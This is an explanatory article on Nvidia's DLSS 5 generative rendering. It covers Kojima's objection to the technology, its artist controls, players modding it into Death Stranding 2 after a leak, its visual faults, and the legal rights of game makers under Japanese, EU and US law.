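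Nvidia replied that the 3D model of Grace had not changed, which is correct because DLSS 5 changes only the finished frame. But people judge the shape of a face largely from its shading. A darker hollow under a cheekbone makes the bone look sharper, and a highlight on a lip makes the lip look fuller, so a character can look like a different person even when her geometry is the same.

Gabriele Leone, Nvidia's director of content technology, made nearly the same point to GamesBeat in defence of the demonstration. Leone, who has worked on Kojima's *Metal Gear Solid V*, said a real person's face "will look completely different" when lit in different ways. His comparison explains how Grace could change so much, but it also supports Kojima, whose team positioned its lamps because light changes a face.

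Jensen Huang was blunter, saying that the critics were "completely wrong" and that developers could "fine-tune the generative AI". According to Creative Bloq, he also described DLSS 5 as "generative control at the geometry level" and denied that it was post-processing of the frame. Developers can adjust it, but "geometry level" is misleading because the model doesn't receive the scene's geometry during play. GamingBolt reports that Huang later said he "doesn't love AI slop" either and that DLSS 5 was different.

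Some people in the industry felt that Nvidia was painting over finished work. A former developer at Rockstar, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, called DLSS 5 a "complete AI re-render", according to Technical Safeer's *We found out at the same time as the public* (2026). Will Smith, a co-founder of the technology outlet Tested, mocked Nvidia for spending years on ray-traced lighting only to replace it with a beauty filter. The former developer's phrase describes the process fairly, but Smith's joke exaggerates, because the game's lighting still guides the result.

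Others were delighted. Oliver Mackenzie of Digital Foundry called the DLSS 5 demo probably the most impressive game demonstration he had seen in his time there, and said that *Starfield*, which otherwise looked "very flat", resembled a game with far more advanced lighting. Wccftech's *I Don’t Think I’ve Seen a Demo Quite as Astonishing* (2026) collected his remarks and noted that the veteran developer JP Kellams had objected to the label "AI filter".

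Daniel Vávra, the director of the medieval role-playing game *Kingdom Come: Deliverance 2*, defended DLSS 5 on 30 August, days after the leak. He posted a character from his own game with and without it and wrote that some people had "literally gone crazy". GamesRadar+'s *Kingdom Come* quotes his description of the picture without DLSS 5 as "a head messed up by the game engine's very limited lighting system". He stressed that the other picture showed the same model with unchanged geometry. He found "the whole AI situation" funny because, he said, every developer he had spoken to over the past year used AI while publicly denying it.

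The directors Vávra and Kojima both responded to DLSS 5 pictures of their own games, very probably made without official support, and reached opposite conclusions. Vávra regarded the original lighting as a defect of his engine, while Kojima said he had chosen his for a reason. The harm DLSS 5 does therefore depends partly on how close the original picture came to what its director wanted.

Nvidia has since said that the March pictures were not typical. Leone said they came from a research model that was slower, produced worse results and did not have all the present controls. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's DLSS 5 hands-on tests* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives gave a different reason at the Gamescom trade fair in August, saying that every intensity slider had been at maximum. Both accounts could be true if the early model had sliders but lacked some of the masks. Either way, the pictures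 Nvidia used to introduce DLSS 5 showed very little of the artists' control it said the technology preserved.

By July, Nvidia had made the controls its main message. At SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, it presented DLSS 5 as "AI expanding graphics" rather than replacing them, and promised to let artists "direct the final frame" (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Hands Over Full Control To Artists*).

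### A face kept in flat, dim light

Kojima's objection is that AI doesn't understand why he lit a scene as he did, which is a more specific concern than control. An invented scene helps to test this claim.

A woman sitting in a tent tells the hero that his friend is alive. She is lying, and the player will find out an hour later. The director doesn't want the player to read her face yet, so the lighting artist removes the main lamp and leaves a weak, even light from all sides. Her eyes have no sparkle, and her cheeks are almost as dark as the creases beside her mouth.

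According to NVIDIA, DLSS 5 can detect from a single frame whether a scene is lit from the front, from behind or by an overcast sky. It may well infer from the pixels and what it has learned about real light that the light in the tent is weak and even. But the model doesn't receive the script, which contains the lie.

The model also can't infer the lie from the picture, because many game faces are flat for a different reason. *Starfield* has no ray tracing, and Tom's Hardware thought its "flatly lit" characters practically came alive with DLSS 5 on. A face left flat by a limited renderer and one kept flat by a careful director can have the same pixels. Kojima is right on this point, because a deterministic model has to treat identical inputs identically, and no amount of training on pictures could teach it to improve the first face and leave the second alone.

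The controls can tell the two cases apart, because a person sets them. A simple formula shows roughly what each one does:

new brightness = old brightness + mask × (tone × broad change + structure × fine change)

The formula follows Nvidia's description, but the company's calculation is more complicated because the settings are inputs to the network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman's cheek has a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the crease beside her mouth has a brightness of 19. At full strength, the model would brighten the whole face by 10 and darken the crease by 6.

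| Setting | Cheek | Crease | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLSS 5 off | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Tone and structure at full | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Tone at zero, structure at full | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Tone at zero, structure at half | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Mask at zero over the face | 20 | 19 | 1 |

Setting tone intensity to zero keeps the scene dim and preserves its colours, but the face doesn't stay flat. With structure at full intensity, the crease stands out seven times as much as before, and the player can see the tension around her mouth. A new reflection in her eyes could also give her away. The director would probably notice the brighter cheek immediately but might miss the crease, so setting tone to zero is a less complete safeguard than Nvidia's phrase about "exact colors" suggests.

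A mask over the face restores both values but creates a smaller problem. DLSS 5 still gives the tent's canvas more depth and the lamp richer shadows, so the untouched face may look flatter than its surroundings and draw the attention that the director wanted to avoid. She could mask the whole shot, but then DLSS 5 would contribute nothing to it.

### Whether settings can replace understanding

Nvidia's best reply to Kojima is that DLSS 5 can keep a face flat without being given the reason. Directors often give instructions without reasons. A lighting technician told to leave a face in shadow can do it without having read the script, and a mask gives DLSS 5 an equivalent instruction. Kojima has also worked for decades with rendering software that calculates how a virtual lamp lights a cheek without any information about why the lamp is there.

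This reply works well for a fixed cutscene. The artist can adjust the result until the director approves it, and players should then see very nearly the same picture. Kojima's team already corrected light shot by shot, so checking each shot again with DLSS 5 on would be tedious but familiar work.

It works less well when the player controls the camera. Suppose the player can walk around the tent during the conversation and bring a lantern close to the woman's face. Someone who knew about the lie would shade the lantern or turn her head away, but a slider set to 0.5 stays there. The ordinary renderer would brighten her face too, but it follows rules that the studio chose and can inspect, such as the lantern's range and colour. DLSS 5 adds patterns learned from other pictures, which nobody at the studio chose, so the studio's artists have to test it to find out what it does in situations they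 never staged.

The controls also work only if someone notices each case in advance. Edward Liu, who leads the research at Nvidia, told GamesBeat that the model must generate "the same character, the same world, the same lighting, the same story". Training against the renderer's records can protect a story told through the shape of a room or the colour of a coat. But the story in the tent depends on the absence of detail, and DLSS 5 is designed to add plausible detail. Unless an artist remembers to mask that shot, the model will process it like any other.

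Leone's defence has the same weak point. He repeated Nvidia's argument that performance limits force artists to leave out detail, and added that no character artist on his games had ever called a character perfect. The argument fits most hair and skin in games very well, but it assumes that artists wanted the detail that is missing. The lighting in the tent, for example, would be just as flat on a computer with unlimited power.

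Kojima allowed that AI under his own control might be different, which leaves some room for Nvidia's reply. He had asked for understanding when he spoke of other people altering an original, but for his own use of AI he mentioned only control. That is a lower standard, and DLSS 5 can partly meet it. With official support he could choose the model, set tone to zero, mask his actors and reject the result. He couldn't decide what the model had learned about faces, and he would have to check his scenes again if the game moved to a new version, as *NBA 2K27* did on 16 October.

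Kojima said he didn't know whether these controls would satisfy him, which is a question of taste. A director who likes to adjust every light might enjoy having another tool, or might resent one that lets them set the strength and location of its effect but not describe the scene.

### Who decides in a studio

Nvidia and its partners usually promise control to "artists" or "developers", as though everyone in a studio agreed. Bethesda, which makes *Starfield*, gave the clearest promise in March. It called the demonstration a very early look, said its art teams would further adjust the lighting and the final effect, and told players that everything would be "under our artists' control" and optional.

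Artists at Capcom apparently had less say. Creative Bloq relays an Insider Gaming report that the announcement surprised people at the company, and that some feared it would lead management to accept generative AI, which Capcom had traditionally opposed. An unnamed Ubisoft developer said, "We found out at the same time as the public". These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and PC Gamer's *Capcom and Ubisoft developers surprised by DLSS 5 announcement* cautions that nobody knows which department the Ubisoft developer works in or how widespread the secrecy was.

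Someone senior at Capcom did know, since Nvidia's announcement quotes Jun Takeuchi, an executive producer and corporate officer at the company. He praised DLSS 5 and said that in Capcom's games "every shadow, texture and ray of light is crafted with intention". If Insider Gaming is right, some of the developers who do that work learned from Nvidia's video that a model had redrawn it. Wccftech's *Resident Evil Requiem Producer Dodges NVIDIA DLSS 5 Question* reports that Masato Kumazawa, the game's producer, later declined to comment directly on his team's part in the demonstration. He did say that players' attachment to the original Grace was a positive, because it meant the team had got her design right.

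The decision could fall to at least four parties with different interests. The director knows what a scene is for, and the lighting artist, who would probably do the masking, knows how the scene achieves it. A publisher may want the promotion that comes with a new Nvidia feature. Engadget's reviewer wondered whether 2K had left the models in *NBA 2K27* "a bit undercooked" to make its partner's technology look better, though he offered no evidence. Nvidia trains the AI models and decides which controls exist. It also benefits when the difference between DLSS 5 off and on is easy to see, which may explain why the sliders were at maximum in March.

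Visual Concepts reportedly tuned DLSS 5 itself for *NBA 2K27*, which shows that a studio can control the tuning. But the person adjusting the settings may not have lit the scene, and may never have been told why it was lit that way. Kojima's complaint that AI doesn't understand intentions can therefore apply to colleagues too, although they can ask the artist what was intended.

If *Death Stranding 2* received official support, Kojima could presumably insist on approving the settings himself because, unlike most directors, he runs the studio that makes his games. He has no such say over players' mods, and Nvidia told Tom's Hardware in March that modders, not developers or Nvidia, would be responsible for the results of those mods.

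## How players put DLSS 5 into Death Stranding 2 without its makers

By the time Kojima spoke on 5 October 2026, a player with a suitable PC could add DLSS 5 to almost any modern game without asking its makers. The player needed a file that Nvidia had built for a different game and a mod that connected that file to the chosen game. Both had been circulating for more than five weeks.

### From the leak to the podcast

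*NBA 2K27* opened to early-access buyers in the last week of August. On 26 August an X user, Renan Maniero, posted about an unfamiliar file in the game's folder, nvngx_dlssnr.dll. Wilson (2026), in *DLSS 5 has leaked, giving modders free reign to test it*, credits him with the find. A DLL is a library of code and data that a program loads when needed. This one was 158 megabytes, most of it the trained network, according to TechSpot's *Modders got Nvidia's controversial DLSS 5 running early* (2026). Anyone who copied the file therefore had the whole model. The name "DLSS 5" doesn't appear in the file, only "NR", presumably for neural rendering, and the game had no menu option to turn it on.

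Modders built their own switch for DLSS 5. The developers of RenoDX had the file working in *Control* by 27 August, and TechRadar names a modder called SpeedLemur as the main person behind it.

Two days later, a new version of RenoDX worked in any game with high-quality upscaling, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia DLSS 5 is getting modded into just about every game* (2026). Screenshots spread from the tool's Discord server, and YouTubers posted comparisons. On 30 August, DSOGaming's *Here Are Fallout 4, Tekken 8, GTA 5, The Last of Us* collected results from more than a dozen games.

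NVIDIA had set the official release for 3 September. Players then copied the DLL from the released game into other titles, according to Digital Foundry's *DLSS 5 Mod Shifts Load to Second GPU, Doubling Frame-Rates and Latency* (2026). This slightly weakens Parker's presumption that Kojima meant the leaked version, because Kojima's fans had about a month to use the official version and the reports of the podcast don't date the fans' pictures.

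Installation also became easier. In August, players had to find the right files on Discord and put them in the right folders. In September, TechRadar described an app called DLSS 5 Swapper, which adds the files automatically once the player drags a game's folder into it. Wolfgang Andermahr of the German hardware site ComputerBase tested the mods that month. He wrote in *DLSS 5 per Mod in TLoU II ausprobiert* on 17 September that there were so many mods, some updated several times a day, that it was almost impossible to keep track.

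After the leak, Nvidia kept its policy of giving players a single switch, though it said developers could offer some of the finer controls in their own settings menus. Two months later, on 3 November, Meikleham (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's controversial DLSS 5 is coming to RTX Remix* that Nvidia was adding DLSS 5 to RTX Remix, its platform for modders to remaster classic games. Remix is for older games, so this isn't official support for *Death Stranding 2*, but Nvidia now offers the technology to people who alter games they didn't make. Sony and Kojima Productions do not appear to have made any statement about the mods, apart from Kojima's comments on his podcast.

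### Why it works in a game whose makers never added it

A game that supports Nvidia's upscaler already sends it a picture and the matching motion vectors for every frame, and DLSS 5 needs much the same data. According to Nvidia, DLSS 5 also uses the same software framework as earlier versions, called Streamline. The mod intercepts the data, passes it to the DLSS 5 file and shows the new picture in place of the old one. Players use sliders in the mod to choose the strength settings that would otherwise come from the studio.

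*Death Stranding 2* on PC supports the upscaler, so it met RenoDX's requirement as soon as the new version appeared on 29 August.

The mod doesn't have to extract the engine's hidden scene data because the model infers shapes and materials from the 2D frame, as Nvidia confirmed in TweakTown's *DLSS 5 only takes 2D rendered frames and motion vectors as input*.

Some mods don't need the upscaler. PC Gamer's *DLSS 5 can be jammed into almost any game now* reports a test of one in *Football Manager 26*, where it added shadows to the matches and a little detail to the tiny players. It also changed the portraits on the players' profile pages, because it worked on the entire finished picture. The article praises this change because the game's invented players usually look like plastic action figures. In a story game, the same approach could alter a photograph on a wall or a face on a map screen.

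This approach works badly when characters move. If a mod takes the finished picture just before it is displayed, the motion vectors are no longer available, and the details the model adds don't stay attached to the skin. PC Gamer described characters who looked as if they had "worms writhing around under their skin", though its writer thought the fault rather suited the half-vampire hero of *The Blood of Dawnwalker*.

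PC Gamer blames the loss of both motion data and depth data (the distance from the camera to each point in the picture). But TweakTown reports that the March model had no access to depth, and Nvidia's researchers don't list it among the inputs either, so the missing motion vectors probably cause the damage. A modder can avoid this in *Death Stranding 2* by hooking into the upscaler, though none of the reports specifies which method Kojima's fans used.

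### The player chooses the settings

A mod applies DLSS 5 without the studio's tuning, masks or approval. According to Wilson, RenoDX gives players sliders for the intensity and style of the effect, along with an automatic mask for skin. PC Gamer found that the mods offered less precise control over where and how strongly DLSS 5 was applied, and concluded that players could now decide how much of a developer's artistic intent to keep.

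A player could make that decision carefully, but it would be a lot of work. A setting that looks good on a sunny hillside may not suit the next dark interior, and a first-time player doesn't know which scenes are coming.

PC Gamer's writer preferred the third of the three available models at 60 to 70 per cent strength, and thought it made scenes and characters look better than the originals. At full strength, he found them oversaturated, with a "very AI look". Players may have had less choice at first, since TechSpot wrote on 29 August that only one of Nvidia's three planned presets seemed to be available.

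Wilson warned that some people might push every slider to the maximum in the hope that their pictures would go viral. The best-known example is a picture of Cloud Strife, the hero of *Final Fantasy VII*, nicknamed "Claude Strife" after an AI chatbot. It apparently shows DLSS 5 at extreme settings, according to PC Gamer's *'Claude Strife'*. Enthusiasts, by contrast, have reason to post the best results, and DSOGaming said it had chosen the most impressive ones for its collection. Neither kind of picture shows what a typical player would see. The pictures that reached Kojima were selected in a similar way, because fans decided which ones were worth sending.

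### What people posted of Death Stranding 2

The press has documented very little about these images. Parker writes that people sent them to Kojima, and GamesRadar+ says his game "got caught up" in the argument, but neither article describes them. *Death Stranding 2* is not among the games in DSOGaming's collection, so it is unclear which characters the images showed, what DLSS 5 did to their skin, eyes and hair, or how strong the effect was. Kojima passed on the only recorded reaction, that the game "looks a little odd with it on".

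The pair of pictures that went viral in March can't fill this gap, because the *Death Stranding 2* picture was made without DLSS 5. But reactions to that picture show what viewers admired in the original game. It shows Sam, who has Norman Reedus's face, and Rasidi calls it "extremely realistic". One person replied that it had "realistic lighting", but that they couldn't tell where the light came from in the DLSS 5 picture beside it. Many people who later saw the modded game had probably seen Sam's face praised as a model of realism.

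The photograph test that works for the athletes in *NBA 2K27* would also work for Sam. It would compare a scene with and without DLSS 5 to a photograph of Reedus from about the time of the game, at a similar angle and in similar light. Features such as the shape of his nose, the position of a mole and the natural colour of his beard shouldn't depend on the lighting. If DLSS 5 brought them closer to the photograph, it improved the likeness.

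DLSS 5 could also make the picture look more like a photograph but less like Reedus. It has no reference picture of him, only the frame and what it has learned about faces in general. It can add believable pores to his cheek, but they won't match his real ones. Parrish quotes a Reddit user who complained that the models "keep putting the same face types on people". If that is right, it would hurt the actors in *Death Stranding 2* more than invented characters, since viewers know what the actors look like.

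A better likeness still wouldn't answer Kojima's criticism. Reedus was 56 when the game came out, so a few extra lines might well make Sam look more like him. But Sam is a character, and the team chose how tired, dirty or old he should look in each scene. In its launch material for *NBA 2K27*, NVIDIA praises the "lifelike warmth" that DLSS 5 gives the skin of the basketball player Cade Cunningham under the arena lights. Warmer skin is clearly an improvement for an athlete in a simulated broadcast, but it could be a mistake for a porter alone in the cold.

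### Jesse's red hair

The best-documented face from the first days of the leak is Jesse Faden's, the heroine of *Control*. She is a useful comparison because she also has a real actor's face, Courtney Hope's, in a game with carefully designed light and colour.

Gizmodo (2026) noticed two changes as soon as the modder turned on DLSS 5. Deeper facial lines made Jesse look older than her roughly 35 years, and her red hair darkened towards burgundy. The hair colour matters more to the story. Most of *Control* takes place in drab grey offices, with flashes of deep orange and red. Gizmodo reads Jesse's red hair as part of that scheme, marking her as the person who disrupts the place, and argues that dulling the colour weakens the character.

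This is very close to what Kojima said about his lighting. But this interpretation is a critic's, and the studio, Remedy, may have had other reasons for the colour.

The settings probably don't explain everything. TechSpot also watched videos of the *Control* mod and found that it significantly altered the lighting and faces "even with relatively conservative settings". Characters kept the structure of their faces but looked dramatically different, with deeper shadows, changed skin shading and altered eyes. If DLSS 5 did the same to Sam, viewers who knew the original well would probably notice, even if they couldn't name a feature that had moved.

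### ComputerBase's test of The Last of Us Part II

Most early judgements came from short clips with unknown settings. Andermahr tested DLSS 5 more systematically in *The Last of Us Part II*, a realistic-looking game about survivors of an epidemic. He examined the effect's intensity, the choice of AI model and the strength of the colour change separately, and measured frame rates at 1440p and 4K on RTX 50 and 40 series cards. He also looked at speeding up DLSS 5 by running it at a lower resolution.

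He writes in his headline that DLSS 5 can shine as a mod or look overdone. He titles one part of his image analysis "One config does not fit all", and in another he lists photorealism as a precondition. He had already tested the official version, which he calls "Creator Intended", in *NBA 2K27* and found a visible leap forward. He was not opposed to the technology, so his warning about overdone results carries more weight.

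A player of *Death Stranding 2* would also have to find one configuration for a long game with many kinds of scene. Sam crosses deserts, snow and dark interiors, and some of the game's most carefully lit moments are close-ups of actors.

*The Last of Us Part II* also shows how hard it is to say which games are realistic enough. Parrish quotes an X user called Del, who seems to have worked on character art at its developer, Naughty Dog. Del wrote that the style there "is NOT photo-realism" and that artists paint the textures by hand to get a controlled look. A model that treats such a face as an imperfect photograph will correct details the artist painted on purpose. The faces in *Death Stranding 2* are closer to photographs, so this danger is smaller, but the game's lighting is just as deliberate.

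Frame rates in other modded games were about as poor as in the official version. PC Gamer relays Nvidia's estimate that DLSS 5 cuts frame rates by 50 to 60 per cent in any game, and the result in *Control* roughly fits that. DSOGaming reports a fall from 140 to 50 frames a second in *Tomb Raider*, which is a 64 per cent loss, or about 13 milliseconds of extra work per frame. Andermahr calls the mods extremely slow on AMD's Radeon cards.

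Modders found two ways to reduce the performance loss, both described by Digital Foundry, though neither was needed just to take a screenshot of Sam. One mod runs DLSS 5 on a second graphics card. With two RTX 5060 Ti cards, *The Blood of Dawnwalker* ran up to 127 per cent faster, but the delay before a frame reached the screen doubled. The other mod runs DLSS 5 before the upscaler, on a lower-resolution image, which loses some quality.

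### Realistic and stylised games

In reports from other games, DLSS 5 generally does best where the original aims for photorealism. Parrish noted that many people were impressed, especially by games with real people in them. Her examples of failure are mostly stylised games. In *Kingdom Hearts 3*, which has Disney characters, the heroes looked drained of colour. An X user who tried DLSS 5 on *Halo* posted a character who is blue from head to foot and wrote that it "struggles to understand" that her face should be blue too.

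The way the model works can explain the blue face. It detects a shape with eyes and a mouth, and nearly all the real faces it could have learned from have human skin colours. It has to infer whether the blue comes from the skin or from a blue lamp, and here it apparently got this wrong.

DSOGaming was delighted with DLSS 5 in *Elden Ring*, a fantasy game whose art style it praised, and said it fixed many of the problems with the characters. It also said nobody could honestly prefer the original Lara Croft in *Tomb Raider*, because she looked flat by comparison. Some of this enthusiasm may be because several of the games it covered favorably are old or have simple character models, so DLSS 5 had a lot to improve.

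DLSS 5 also had failures in realistic games. Gizmodo reported that the heroine of *Wuchang: Fallen Feathers*, an action game set in China, came to look more like a supermodel. It also thought that driving through the city in *Cyberpunk 2077* could look more vibrant. These reports suggest that DLSS 5 gives good results when a game's style is close to photography and the original has visible technical weaknesses. *Death Stranding 2* meets the first condition but hardly the second.

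### Faults of the mod and faults of the model

A fault probably comes from the mod if changing the settings or connecting the motion vectors removes it. It probably comes from the model if it also appears in Nvidia's official demonstrations or in a game that a studio tuned itself. This test divides the reported faults as follows.

| Fault | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skin that crawls or flickers | Mostly the mod | PC Gamer saw it when motion data was missing; DSOGaming could usually reduce flicker by changing settings |
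| Garish, overdrawn faces | The player's settings, but also the model at full strength | They improved at 60 to 70 per cent; Nvidia's own pictures in March had the same problem |
| Extra lines and an older look | The model | Gizmodo saw it in *Control*, and GamesBeat in the official *NBA 2K27* |
| Changed hair colour | The model, though settings can limit it | It happened to Jesse in *Control* and to Grace in Nvidia's March video |
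| Human skin colour on a blue face | The model | It has to guess materials from the picture |
| Large loss of frame rate | The model | The official version has it too |

Players are clearly responsible for some cases. One modder quoted by Parrish ran DLSS 5 three times over the same picture and advertised the result as "manmade horrors beyond your comprehension". No studio would ship that, and it is poor evidence for judging the technology.

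The only description of the *Death Stranding 2* images is "odd", which could fit almost any row of the table. If a slider at its maximum or a missing motion vector caused the oddness, official support would probably remove it. If DLSS 5 aged Sam or warmed his skin colour, Kojima's artists would have to find each affected scene and turn the effect down or mask it to restore the picture they had already finished.

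## What legal say a game's makers have when others alter its picture

Kojima "wouldn't want someone changing it too much", and in some countries an author can enforce such a wish in court. Japanese law lets authors object to almost any change they did not want, while an American court has allowed players to alter games at home. Nobody appears to have sued over a picture altered by DLSS 5, and the main precedents long predate generative rendering or have nothing to do with it. Their meaning for Kojima is therefore a matter of reasoning from older cases. (A copyright dispute did briefly take NVIDIA's DLSS 5 trailer off YouTube, but it concerned an Italian news channel's automated claims on the video.)

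### The right of integrity

Copyright includes economic rights that an author can transfer to someone else, such as the right to copy, sell or adapt a work. Many countries also give authors moral rights, which protect their personal connection to the work. One of these, the right of integrity, lets an author object to certain alterations.

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, sets the international minimum. An author may object to a "distortion, mutilation or other modification" that would harm "his honor or reputation", even after transferring the economic rights. A picture that merely looks "a little odd" may not meet that standard. A grotesque one would make a stronger case, but viewers who know that a player made it have little reason to think less of Kojima.

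Japan's standard is easier for an author to meet. Article 20 of its Copyright Act lets authors refuse any modification "contrary to the author's intention", according to the translation in the Copyright Research and Information Center's *Copyright Law of Japan* (2026). They don't have to show harm to their reputation. Kojima's complaint that he had a reason for his lighting is close to this standard, and a record of why his team lit a scene as it did could serve as evidence of his intention.

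Article 20 has exceptions, but DLSS 5 doesn't fit them well. One allows changes that make a computer program run more effectively, whereas DLSS 5 changes the picture and slows the game down. Another allows changes that are unavoidable given the nature of the work and how people use it, but a player can leave DLSS 5 off.

Kojima can't rely on Article 20 outside Japan. Under the Berne Convention, the extent of an author's protection depends on the law of the country where the author claims it. The United States grants a right of integrity only for a narrow class of artworks, which excludes audiovisual works such as games.

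### Who counts as the author

The right of integrity belongs to the author, who may not be the person who did the work. Under Article 15 of Japan's Copyright Act, a company is the author of what an employee creates on the job at its direction, if it publishes the work under its own name. A contract or the company's employment rules can provide otherwise. An employed lighting artist or director therefore normally has no right of integrity in the scenes they work on.

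If Article 15 doesn't apply to a film, Article 16 gives authorship to the people who shape the film as a whole, for example through direction or art direction. This could help a freelance director, but only if a court treats the game as a film. Japanese judges have disagreed about that. In the memory card case described below, the appeal court changed the lower court's classification of the game as a film work, according to a translation from SOFTIC, a Japanese software foundation.

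The economic rights to *Death Stranding 2* seem to belong to Kojima's side. His studio announced in November 2024 that it "now has full ownership of the DEATH STRANDING IP", as quoted in Pure Xbox's *Kojima Productions Now Owns Death Stranding IP Following Xbox Release* (2024). The copyright notice in Kojima Productions' *DEATH STRANDING 2 ON THE BEACH NOW AVAILABLE ON PLAYSTATION 5* (2025) names the company and Hideo Kojima, and credits Sony Interactive Entertainment with producing the game. Sony published the game and may have rights under its contract with the studio, but neither statement presents Sony as the owner.

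It is less clear whether the game's author is Kojima, his company or both. The Berne Convention presumes that the person named on a work in the usual way is its author, which favours Kojima. But a Japanese court might decide that he made the game as part of his job at Kojima Productions and that the company is the sole author. If they were joint authors, Article 64 of Japan's Copyright Act would require them to agree before either could exercise the moral rights.

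This hardly matters while Kojima runs the company, because he can decide for both himself and the company. It would matter if he left, since moral rights can't be transferred under Article 59, and a company that is the author would keep them. Kojima went through a similar separation in 2015, when he set up his own studio and *Metal Gear* stayed with his former employer, Konami.

### Japan: the memory card case

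Konami also brought the leading Japanese case on altered games, over *Tokimeki Memorial*. The player takes the role of a student who spends three years at high school trying to get the girl he likes best to declare her love for him. He has nine visible scores, including sport, science and appearance, which start low. Every choice raises some and lowers others, and three hidden scores track what the girl thinks of him.

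A company imported and sold 522 memory cards holding ready-made scores. Some of the data gave the player very high scores just after he entered the school, so girls appeared much earlier than they should have. Other data took the player straight to the days before graduation and guaranteed the declaration of love.

In *Judgment upon the case where use of a memory card was held* (2001), the Supreme Court of Japan found that using the card infringed Konami's right of integrity. The judges reasoned that the scores express the main character's personality and that the story develops as they change. The card replaced them with scores that were impossible in normal play, which took the story beyond its planned range. The seller had to pay damages because it had distributed a card meant only for modifying the game, expecting people to use it. Konami had claimed compensation for mental suffering,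 which shows how literally Japanese law can treat a company as an author.

A later case is closer to DLSS 5 because it concerned a character's appearance. The software company West Side released an editor for saved games that replaced the normal model of Kasumi, a fighter in *Dead or Alive 2*, with a naked one used elsewhere. Tecmo, the game's developer, argued that the software distorted the original intention of the game's creators, according to GameSpot's *Tecmo wins judgment*. Tecmo won in the Tokyo District Court and a higher court, and West Side had to pay two million yen, then about £10,000, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Tecmo wins "naked Kasumi" court case*. The case suggests that a change can infringe in Japan without affecting the plot, though undressing a character is a much more drastic change than deepening the shadows on her face.

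### The European Union: Sony v Datel

Datel sold software and a motion sensor for Sony's portable PlayStation console. In the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*, its products gave players unlimited use of a speed booster and unlocked drivers they would otherwise have had to earn. The software ran alongside the game and changed values the game temporarily stored in the console's memory, but it did not change the game's code.

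Sony sued in Germany, where it won in part in 2012 and then lost on appeal. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the directive on computer programs protects such values. The court ruled in *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024) that it does not, as long as nobody can use them to reproduce the program. The directive protects source code, the instructions as written, and object code, their machine-readable form, because its purpose is to stop people copying programs without permission. It does not protect a program's functions or the elements through which people use them.

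The ruling is limited in scope. The European Commission wanted the judges to consider the EU's general copyright directive as well, but they declined because the German court had not asked about it. They also had no reason to discuss moral rights, since Sony had relied on its exclusive right to authorise changes to its program.

### The United States: the Game Genie

Galoob's Game Genie fitted between a Nintendo cartridge and the console. When the cartridge sent a particular byte of data, the device blocked it and sent a different value. Players could change up to three features at once, for example to get more lives or float over obstacles. The data on the cartridge stayed the same, and the effects were temporary.

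In *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.*, Nintendo argued that the display altered by Galoob's device was a derivative work, a new version that only the copyright owner may make or authorise. Judge Farris (1992), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected this because the display did not incorporate Nintendo's work in any "concrete or permanent form". He compared the device to a kaleidoscope, which doesn't necessarily create an unlawful work when someone points it at protected art.

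The court added that even if the displays were derivative works, players were making fair use of them. Players had paid for their games and were altering them for private enjoyment at home, and the court said a company that distributes a work "cannot dictate how that work is to be enjoyed". Nintendo had shown no likely harm to its sales and had no plans to sell altered versions of existing games.

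### A player who changes the picture at home

All of these devices differ from a DLSS 5 mod in what they changed and in what produced the final picture.

| Device | What it changed | What produced the final picture | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tokimeki Memorial* memory card | The character's scores | The game | Early meetings and a guaranteed ending |
| Datel's software | Values in the console's memory | The game | Fewer restrictions |
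| Game Genie | Bytes sent by the cartridge | The game | Extra lives and new abilities |
| DLSS 5 mod | The finished frame | Nvidia's model | None, apart from a lower frame rate |

A DLSS 5 mod leaves the rules and plot alone, which helps the player because it interferes less with the game as a game. But it replaces every picture the player sees, which hurts the player because the pictures are the part of *Death Stranding 2* that Kojima was defending.

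In the United States, a player who uses DLSS 5 at home is probably safe from a copyright claim. A DLSS 5 frame normally disappears within a fraction of a second, and the model can't produce it without the game, much as the Game Genie could show nothing without a cartridge. A studio could reply that the Game Genie only changed what the console drew, whereas DLSS 5 draws the final picture. Even if a court accepted this, the player could argue fair use. That defence would be weaker if the studio planned to sell its own version with DLSS 5, because the mod might then compete with it.

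Sherman (2026) sees more risk. His article *Frame by Frame*, published in an undergraduate law journal, is a rare legal analysis of DLSS 5. He argues that the output may well be a derivative work because it transforms copyrighted frames, and that it serves the same purpose as the original, which counts against fair use. But he doesn't discuss the Game Genie case, the most obvious obstacle to applying his argument to someone playing at home.

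In the EU, *Sony v Datel* probably prevents a studio from using the software directive against a mod that doesn't change the game's code, because nobody can rebuild a program from a finished frame. The studio could still try general copyright law or a national right of integrity.

Japan is the riskiest of the three for players. The Supreme Court found that people who used the memory card had themselves infringed Konami's right. The act lets people copy works for private use, but under Article 50 such exceptions do not affect moral rights. But the court objected to a story that went beyond its planned range, and DLSS 5 doesn't change Sam's story when it changes the lighting on his face. A strict reading of Article 20 would also cover turning up the colour on a television, which no court is likely to want. Kojima's phrase "too much" suggests a more practical limit, based on how far the picture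 is changed.

The fans who posted altered pictures of the game took a slightly greater legal risk than those who only played with the mod. A saved screenshot is much more permanent than a passing frame, so the main argument in the Game Genie case doesn't apply to it, and Japan's exception for private copying doesn't cover public distribution.

### The person who distributes the tool

Under the reasoning in the Game Genie case, a toolmaker is not liable for helping players do something lawful. If altering the picture at home is fair use, the tool's main purpose is lawful. Tecmo sued the operators of an American fan site over patches that undressed its characters, accusing them of breaking copy protection, among other things. The two sides settled out of court, according to Game Developer, so the court never ruled on the altered pictures.

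Game companies still make versions of Nintendo's argument. According to the law firm Cooley, Bungie sued the makers of a *Destiny 2* cheating tool in 2021, claiming that the tool created a derivative work by marking other players' locations on the screen. Bungie also accused them of using its code, which a general DLSS 5 mod doesn't need to do.

According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-159/23* (2024), the EU's software directive doesn't let a rights holder prohibit the marketing of software that only changes temporary values in memory. This favours toolmakers, but it leaves the same gaps for them as for players.

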